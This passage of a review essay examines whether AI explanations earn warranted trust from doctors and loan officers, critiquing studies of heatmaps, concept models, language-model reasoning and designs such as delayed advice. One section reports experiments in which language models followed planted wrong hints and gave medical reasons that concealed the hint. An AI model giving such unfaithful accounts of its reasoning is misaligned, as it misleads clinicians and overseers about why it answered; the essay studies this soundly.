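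Han and colleagues report that the doctors' first two differences were significant. The test statistics published for the doctors are identical to those for a group judging butterflies, which looks like a copying error, so the exact level of significance is uncertain. The third difference suggests that the doctors didn't ignore faithfulness altogether, but it missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.0026).

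Another part of the experiment suggests that the cause was knowledge of the task rather than something peculiar to doctors. Participants also judged models that distinguish male from female monarch butterflies, after the researchers had taught the difference to the students but not the doctors. The students rated models 1.05 to 1.5 points higher when the heatmap matched what they had just learned. When the heatmap was implausible, the doctors rated models 0.8 points higher if it was faithful, so they could use the score when they did not know the task well.

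The evidence is much weaker for Han and colleagues' conclusion that lay people base their trust on faithfulness. The 0.8-point difference was the only significant one of the four, and the students judging X-rays hardly responded to faithfulness.

The doctors mostly judged whether the reasoning in an explanation was good, and gave much less weight to whether the model had actually used that reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation supports warranted trust only if both are true. If a system doesn't show how faithful its explanations are, doctors can judge them only by how plausible they seem.

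Expertise can still protect people from wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better than lay people. But a doctor who can recognise a wrong diagnosis may not notice when the explanation for a correct diagnosis is false.

### Shuffled reasons for insulin doses

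If experts judge explanations by plausibility, implausible explanations should at least make them cautious. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a post-hoc method lists the facts that raised or lowered each dose, such as recent blood glucose readings.

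Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the system's recommendations, and finally with explanations as well. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the improvement from adding explanations was not significant. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then to 8.49.

In another test with ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they paired facts with the wrong effects on the dose. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations wouldn't make sense even in rare clinical situations. The clinicians, who didn't know about the shuffling, benefited less from these explanations than from the real ones, and some did worse than with no explanation. The shuffling affected the less experienced clinicians most.

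He and colleagues report only a "benefit" score that combines accuracy and confidence, so we can't tell how each one changed. If clinicians became less confident because they noticed that the reasons made no sense, they were responding sensibly. If they stayed confident and chose worse doses, the false reasons led them away from good advice. The study was also small, and the clinicians saw the shuffled explanations last.

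The way He and colleagues improved their real explanations shows how good intentions could create misleading ones. One patient's lunchtime dose had been halved the day before and their blood glucose had risen, which should count in favour of a larger dose, but the original explanation showed it counting in favour of a smaller one. The researchers added constraints to prevent explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge, and the new explanation showed the effect in the right direction. The explanations' top ten reasons included 58.6% of the reasons that specialists considered most important before the constraints were added, and 80.6% afterwards.

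But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the model that recommends the doses. If the model really recommended less insulin because blood glucose had risen, doctors would need to know, and the improved explanation would hide it. The researchers compared the explanations with another measure of what influenced the model, and found that past insulin doses mattered by both measures. This is reassuring about the overall pattern, but it doesn't show that the explanation for a particular patient is faithful.

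### Does expert vocabulary hide errors?

Concept-based explanations use experts' own terms, so they are likely to seem plausible. A dermatologist might find "irregular streaks" a convincing reason for a diagnosis of melanoma even if the streaks are absent or the model did not use them. By contrast, a heatmap that highlights the background of the image would look odd straight away.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of whether this makes errors harder to notice. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays, with an AI suggesting one finding per image, such as pneumonia. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw no explanation for a quarter of the images. For the rest, they saw a heatmap, a short text in the language of radiology reports, or both. The AI generated each text to fit the finding it had already predicted.

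Participants liked the text explanations best and the heatmaps least. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with texts, although both used the same model. But when the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate with texts than with heatmaps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both together (by 7.3 points). The texts did the most harm when they described the X-ray fairly accurately but the suggested finding was wrong. In those cases, participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than without an explanation.

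This supports the worry about expert vocabulary but doesn't prove it, because text explanations differ from heatmaps in other ways. A fluent sentence might be persuasive even in everyday words. A fairer test would compare doctors' responses to the same reasons written in technical terms and in plain language.

### Can experts check the concepts?

Experts can check named concepts more easily than heatmaps. A dermatologist can look for the streaks on the patient's skin, and a loan officer can look up the missed payment in the file. A highlighted patch gives them nothing as specific to check.

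*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. For example, working out whether a maze has a solution takes time, but anyone can quickly check a route that the model has drawn. Of the 29 experiments in the paper's table, only five used explanations that allowed such checking. In all five, people working with the model did better than either did alone. None of the other 24 showed such a gain that was clearly due to the explanations. But Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern may look neater than it is.

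Concepts only partly meet this standard. A list of correct findings doesn't prove a diagnosis the way a valid route proves that a maze can be solved, since Kayser and colleagues' study included accurate descriptions of wrongly diagnosed X-rays. A wrong finding doesn't disprove a diagnosis either, since many of the correct diagnoses that Nahiduzzaman and colleagues examined came with wrong concepts. If the concept scores leak other information, a doctor could confirm every concept without learning what the diagnosis depended on.

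People also have to do the checking. Bogani and colleagues gave them nearly ideal conditions for it in the sparrow experiment. All six features were clearly visible in every picture, and anyone who corrected all of the model's mistakes about them would have seen the right species. Yet when the model was wrong, people who could edit the features identified only 60% of the birds correctly, or 65% if those who never edited a feature are left out.

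In the skin study by Furby and colleagues, five of the 12 doctors never changed a concept. They may have checked the concepts and agreed with them, so this result doesn't show that they were careless. But a hospital can't assume that doctors are checking concepts just because they have the option to correct them.

Expert vocabulary is most likely to expose a model's errors when experts can look up or plainly see what the terms refer to. People who imagined applying for credit, for example, nearly always caught the false debt-collection account. "Suspicious delivery" and "irregular border" leave more room for judgement, and two dermatologists looking at the same mole often choose different criteria. Errors are most likely to stay hidden behind terms like these, because an expert who expects the model to be right may accept a doubtful concept without realising that it is doubtful.

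### Who gains from unearned trust?

Vendors could gain from misleading explanations that help sell their models, and lenders could gain from ones that hide discrimination. None of these studies shows a vendor or lender using explanations in these ways. Lakkaraju and Bastani warn of "adversarial actors" but don't say who they might be.

There is better evidence that developers have a reason to want more trust. A hospital in Shanghai has used He and colleagues' insulin system since December 2022. The researchers argue that explanations could increase adoption of such systems by making clinicians more confident. But in their own study, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. A hospital could therefore adopt a system because its doctors feel surer of their decisions, even if those decisions are no better.

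Researchers have sometimes treated trust as a goal in itself. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), the explicit mission of research on visual explanations of AI has traditionally been "to enhance trust". The article calls for visualizations that also support scepticism.

The closest evidence about lenders is Chan's experiment, in which people who earned more when loans were repaid were more likely to avoid explanations that could reveal bias. They benefited from avoiding these explanations. None of them were given a misleading explanation, but a lender with the same incentive would have little reason to question one that left out race.

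Unearned trust may not last. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that people eventually lose trust in a model if they keep relying on wrong outputs. But they first have to find out that the outputs were wrong, which can take a long time in lending. Discrimination can stay hidden even longer, because a lender that refuses good borrowers never learns that they would have repaid.

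## Do the written reasons of language models earn warranted trust?

In Kayser and colleagues' X-ray study, doctors caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when its explanations were short texts than when they were heatmaps. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce such texts for almost any question. They are trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of writing, so they can follow a diagnosis with several fluent paragraphs in a specialist's vocabulary.

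A language model's written reasons are another output of a black box, even though they look like the steps of an interpretable model. The model computes each word from all the text before it, so the reasons can affect the answer only if they come before it. Even then, the model also computes the answer from the original question, like a concept bottleneck model whose predictor receives the image as well as the concepts. The reasons may determine the answer or make no difference to it, and a doctor can't tell which by reading them.

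Doctors seem to trust the reasons that language models write for their answers. But there is little evidence that these reasons help doctors reject wrong answers, and good evidence that they can leave out what produced the answer.

### Do the reasons show what determined the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons deserve trust by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether the reasons mention it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to three models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a hint, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time (51%), and the other two models' explanations almost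 never did. Explanations that left out the hint gave readers medical reasons for an answer that came from it.

If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis in a question, a model might likewise answer with that diagnosis and give reasons that don't mention the doctor's suggestion. But the experiment's hints were much blunter, so the rates could be lower in practice.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, studied three reasoning models, which write out a series of steps, called a trace, before they answer. Inserting sentences into the traces reliably changed the answers. But when the researchers asked the models to explain the changed answers, more than 90% of the explanations left out the most extreme insertions. A doctor who asks a model to justify its answer afterwards gets new text that may not match the trace.

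Another test is to remove something the model cited and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote part of the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed clinical concepts that six models, most of them small, had cited for their answers to 150 exam questions. The answer changed in 23.3% of removals. This share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

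That conclusion is too strong, because an answer can stay the same even when the missing concept played a part in it. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would probably make the same diagnosis without the cough, even though all three findings counted. A well-supported answer should stay the same when one finding is removed, and it is also more likely to be correct. A changed answer doesn't show that the missing concept mattered, either. For three of the six models, rewording the question without removing anything changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. The planted hints are better evidence, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer in those tests.

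Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that fewer than 18% of the steps written by general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 were necessary for their answers, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics problems. A model that can answer a medical question without working through it may therefore give reasons that reveal little about how it reached the answer.

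Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of testing its outputs, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had compared this activity with the model's stated reasoning.

### Physicians and a visible trace

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three US physicians to judge outputs for 315 clinical cases with images. The main model was OpenAI's o3, run in June 2025. It could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and its trace showed each of these steps. The physicians compared this trace with one from o3 without tools. They then ranked the answers from both versions of o3 and from the older GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them.

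The physicians preferred the trace with tools in 265 cases (84.1%). They ranked its answer first in 57.7% of those cases, but in only one of the other 50. But the same physician judged both the trace and the answer, so a wrong answer may have lowered their opinion of the trace, rather than the reverse.

Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when physicians ranked a wrong answer first, and as distrust when they ranked a right answer lower. The model with tools was right in 110 cases and wrong in 205. Physicians ranked its answer first in 49 of the 205 wrong cases, an over-reliance rate of 23.9%. They ranked its answer lower in five of the 110 right cases, which the paper reports as 4.6%.

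These rates don't show what physicians would do with a patient, because the ranking forced them to put one answer first. One answer had to count as over-reliance even if all three were wrong, and one had to count as distrusted if two were right. The forced ranking could explain much of the 52.9% distrust rate for the version without tools, which was right in about 70 cases.

The low rate of distrust suggests that the physicians could often recognise a right answer. They may have relied on their own knowledge rather than the traces, and the study can't rule this out because nobody ranked the same answers without a trace. It also can't separate the effect of physicians seeing the tools from the effect of the model using them, because the model was right more often with tools (35% of cases, compared with 22%).

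### Wrong advice from language models

Trials with deliberate errors show more directly how doctors respond when a language model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

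Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes some who never saw the errors.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again put errors into three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the 72 physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Information about accuracy helped them, without a better account of the model's reasoning.

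Neither trial varied the reasons that came with the advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied them in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

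| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis and reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges show separate results for correct and incorrect explanations.)

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw just the diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Radiologists did much better with the reasoning than with the list of five, but that may be more because the list hurt than because the reasoning helped, since seeing five options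 could make doctors less likely to think of a sixth.

Some of the gain also came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses five percentage points more accurate. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. When they analysed all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the results still favoured the reasoning. It may have helped doctors accept right answers, but there is no sign that it helped them reject wrong ones.

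*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians agreed with a language model's diagnoses more often when it gave written explanations, even though the explanations contained a notable number of errors. The fluency of the text may have persuaded them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

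### Reasons with sources

Doctors can check citations, and in Yan and colleagues' study, citations were the most common reason for preferring the trace with tools (119 of 265 cases). In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how citations relate to reliance. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

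Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions where advice could have corrected or misled the physician.

| Physician's response | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

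Physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. The model was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians judged that at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. But a passage can be about the right disease without establishing the diagnosis, and physicians who had the right answer usually abandoned it when they saw support for a wrong one.

The second row comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have judged the passages more generously because they already found the answer convincing. The study also had no group without citations, so it can't show whether citations made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers overall.

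### Text that explains a chart

Language models can also describe other models' explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online workers seven explanation graphics, including SHAP charts and heatmaps, for tasks such as predicting credit risk. Each worker saw every graphic with and without a description written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the description, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

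Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people had understood the graphics, could spot errors or would rely on the predictions more appropriately. The models were the same with and without the text, so they were equally reliable. People who felt a greater increase in understanding also tended to gain more trust, but the researchers acknowledge that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding.

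Some of the extra trust may also have come from favourable test results reported in the texts. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about a heatmap for faulty circuit boards said that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. People who saw only the graphic didn't get this information. Such results can be a good reason to trust a model, but they don't show that the text made the graphic clearer.

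### Checking the facts in a credit explanation

A loan officer may not know whether a borrower will default, but can check whether an explanation gets the borrower's income right. If explanations contained factual errors more often when the model's answer was wrong, those errors could serve as a warning. Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025) investigated this at American Express in *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*. They had three small language models classify 100 credit applicants from a public German dataset and explain each classification.

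Between 16% and 32% of the explanations contained a factual error, depending on the model and whether the applicant was a good or bad risk. Between 52% and 82% contained faulty logic, such as counting a bad sign in the applicant's favour. The researchers report that both kinds of error were significantly related to whether the classification was correct.

The published statistics don't support this. The researchers used a chi-squared test to look for a link between errors in the explanations and the models' accuracy, separately in two groups of 50 applicants. For two yes-or-no properties, that test can't give a value above the number of cases, yet eight of the twelve published values are above 50. The published values instead fit a test of whether the cases are spread evenly over the four possible combinations. They imply that two of the models were either right about all 50 applicants in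 one group or wrong about all 50. Explanation errors couldn't have been related to accuracy in those groups, because accuracy didn't vary, yet those groups gave the two strongest results for factual errors.

A warning based on factual errors might still work with a larger model, but this study doesn't show that it would. The study also had no human participants, so it didn't test whether loan officers would notice the errors or trust the model less because of them.

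### Are named concepts a better basis for trust?

None of these studies compared how experts respond to a language model's reasons and to a bottleneck model's concepts when the predictions are the same, so we can't say which leads to better decisions. The results on wrong advice are similar so far. Dermatologists were no more likely to reject wrong diagnoses when they saw the melanoma model's criteria, and radiologists were no more likely to do so when they saw GPT-4's reasoning. The one encouraging result for concepts came from lay people judging fraudulent emails, and it was only just statistically significant.

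The stronger argument for concepts is that users can know how concepts affect the answer. In a strict bottleneck model with a simple predictor, users can correct a concept and see exactly how the answer changes. A doctor can also tell a language model that a finding is absent and ask again, but the new answer may differ because of the wording, or because the model treats the correction as a hint. Leakage weakens the bottleneck model's advantage, but developers can test for it and restrict what the predictor receives. A language model, by contrast, always receives the whole question.

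Because language models don't need a fixed list of concepts, their written reasons can mention a rare drug reaction or an odd detail in a loan application that no developer thought to label. An expert can then check it against the patient or the file. The reasons are therefore useful as suggestions about what to check, even when they don't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

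## Which designs bring trust closer to a model's reliability?

Besides improving explanations, designers can help people judge a model's advice by changing when it appears or by telling them how often the model has been right. Some of these designs have reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they often take extra time, and researchers have rarely tested them on professionals.

### Making people think first

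Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt people who would otherwise accept advice without much thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps and showed how each would affect carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

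One forcing design made people choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them revise their choice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| Support | Right ingredient removed, all meals | Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
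|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Explanation with forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people using it still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that forcing also made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% without it). With a more accurate AI, that loss could outweigh the gain from reduced over-reliance.

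Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without it, a difference that was not significant. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to remove the wrong ingredient when the AI suggested it, but not significantly more likely to remove the right one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that the 30-second wait achieved more than the button. But a button also lets people avoid looking. Chan's participants often avoided explanations when their bonus depended on repayment. People can also ignore the option to correct concepts, and about a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never tried it.

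Forcing may also fail in harder tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

### Giving away less of the answer

If a model gives only a partial answer, users have to work out the rest. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 US critical-care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Each physician chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six complex cases, one of them without advice. For the other cases, some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and the rest saw options to avoid. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

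| Advice | Optimal treatment chosen | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, and significantly better than with options to avoid. The researchers had expected the vaguer formats to protect physicians from bad advice. No format was significantly better than no advice, although the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077).

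Physicians often adapted a poor recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it. They chose a treatment one step away from a poor recommendation, such as slightly more fluid, in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% among physicians without advice. When the recommendation was good, they did this less often than physicians without advice. A measure of agreement would count these adapted treatments as rejections, even though the advice probably influenced them.

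But physicians may not always have recognised poor advice. Seeing a recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. The benefit of adapting a recommendation may depend on where the best treatments happened to lie in these six cases.

One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". The median decision across the whole study took 106 seconds, but that figure doesn't show how much time each format added.

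### Advice as a second check

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues tested whether professionals do better if they see a model's advice only after finishing their own work (*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, 2025). Eight sleep specialists marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. In some sessions they had the AI's suggestions from the start, and in others they used the suggestions to check their finished markings.

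Half of the sessions used a black box. In the other half, the AI also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced each suggestion. The researchers call this version "white box", but it was the same neural network with post hoc explanations.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of real arousals that a scorer finds with the share of marked arousals that are real. A perfect score is 1.

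| Help from the AI | Median minutes | Specialist with AI | AI alone | Specialist's score relative to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, black box | 18 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 78% |
| From the start, with explanations | 36 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Later check, black box | 38 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 69% |
| Later check, with explanations | 66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 90% |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance in the later check by about 30%, based on the 90% and 69% in the last column. The specialists' own scores rose by about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. Each kind of help was also paired with a different patient's recording, and all eight specialists had the same pairings. Dividing by the AI's score adjusts for how hard each recording was for the AI, but not for how hard it was for people.

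The results depend even more on which annotations are treated as correct. These scores measure agreement with the annotations in the dataset used to train the AI. Kraft and colleagues also compared the later checks with a consensus of expert scorers, combining the sessions with and without explanations. Against that consensus, specialists scored 0.57 both before and after seeing the AI's suggestions. They found more of the consensus arousals (84%, up from 69%), but a smaller share of their markings were correct (44%, down from 51%). The suggestions brought specialists closer to the AI's training annotations without improving their overall score against the expert consensus.

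Explanations raised reported trust. Specialists rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. Kraft and colleagues describe one specialist's trust as misplaced. This person said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly and accepted most of its suggestions, but scored lowest against the consensus both before and after seeing the AI's suggestions.

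Explanations roughly doubled the time specialists needed, partly because the researchers required them to study the explanations. Using the AI as a later check also took about twice as long as using it from the start. Six of the eight specialists preferred to use it from the start, although they liked the explanations. A sleep clinic would therefore need better evidence that the slowest option improves accuracy before asking its staff to spend an hour on it.

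### When an algorithm contradicts itself

In lending, explanations have helped professionals choose which advice to reject. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this by having human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale.

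ASU News reports that loan officers made better decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the algorithm's recommendations critically. Lu describes this in the article as letting them see the rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, but the size of the gain depended on what the evaluators could see.

The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from correcting a few mistakes. According to Lu, seeing the rationale made evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm more likely to be right, but not much more frequent. They rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. Lu considers this fairer, because wrongful rejections harm applicants. But a fall in the total number of rejections doesn't by itself show that the lender treated different groups more equally.

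Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to cases where the algorithm's output seemed contradictory. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant while most of the factors it displayed counted in the applicant's favour. These contradictions prompted evaluators to disagree with the algorithm and helped them do so when it was wrong. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also caused disagreement but did not improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

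Explanations can reveal when an algorithm's reasons conflict with a loan officer's beliefs or with the algorithm's own recommendation. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) reports from another field experiment that explanations make conflicts between an algorithm and people's existing beliefs more noticeable, and that this affects their decisions. Either the officer or the algorithm could be wrong in such a conflict, so the officer has better grounds to investigate when the algorithm's reasons don't fit its own recommendation.

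Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* suggests a similar conclusion. In that microloan experiment, evaluators reduced defaults only when they had both explanations and extensive information. But the two studies share authors and have similar designs, so they are not fully independent evidence.

### What lenders add by overruling a model

Other field studies examine what lenders contribute when they can depart from a model, but don't test explanations. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 firms that let business customers pay later. A neural network recommended how much credit to give each customer, and a random half of the firms got a slider for adjusting the recommendation.

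Firms with the slider departed further from the model, and on average their customers later paid more reliably. But credit risk fell only for private customers with no public financial statements or social-media accounts. The firms' own knowledge probably added most for these customers, because the model had less information about them. When several firms competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk but also won more future sales. Some firms may therefore have departed from the model to win sales, not because they thought its risk estimate was wrong.

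In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. After seeing an AI's recommendation, loan officers interviewed each applicant for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. Their changes to the AI's recommendations increased profit in 52% of cases, but reduced it on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether an applicant's family would help with repayment. They did worse when they had personal connections to the applicant or were probably tired. Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI's decisions would have earned. They also studied only approved loans, so the average leaves out any benefit from officers rejecting bad ones.

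Lenders can earn less when people have full control. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% lower default rates. Together, these studies suggest that lenders should be most willing to overrule a model when they have information the model lacks.

### Showing confidence and past performance

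People could use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check, provided that the model is usually right when its confidence is high and more often wrong when it is low. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, one comparison group saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, but did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the explanation. Stated confidence can also mislead people when it is a poor guide to accuracy, as it was in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

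Studies of professionals give better support for showing users how a model has performed. Physicians using ChatGPT did better when they saw its accuracy and other language models' ratings of its advice. But the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the accuracy figure, which was the same for every case.

Shen argues that people need to know how a model behaves rather than how it works, so developers should give users understandable evidence of its performance on the tasks and kinds of cases they care about. In Shen's view, users who can run the model on their own cases can judge whether to trust it, even if it is a black box. If Shen is right, a hospital that has tested a model thoroughly on its own patients doesn't need explanations.

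One objection is that a doctor can't tell from an average which patient the model will get wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues estimated from the records of 6,928 patients that following their sepsis model would lead to better outcomes overall than the treatments clinicians had chosen. But this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. A doctor who knew only the overall result might trust the model most in these complex cases, where its advice was least useful.

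This is a good objection to relying on a single average, but not to relying on past performance. The researchers found the weakness by measuring performance separately in complex cases, without explaining any recommendations. Suppose a model is right in 95% of simple cases and 70% of complex ones, and a fifth of cases are complex. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case could reach 92% by following the model in simple cases and ignoring it in complex ones.

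Narrower groups contain fewer past cases, which makes the model's accuracy harder to estimate. If the model was right for 14 of 20 patients with a rare combination of conditions, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. A doctor can't tell from this record whether to follow the model. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when data are scarce or when users can't specify in advance everything they want from a model.

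An explanation might reveal a problem with an individual case, such as a false entry in a credit file, but Fok and Weld argue that the explanation has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

A good track record could also discourage people from checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves, so a better AI can sometimes lead to worse joint decisions. A loan officer who knows that a model is right 95% of the time may read the file less closely and miss a false entry.
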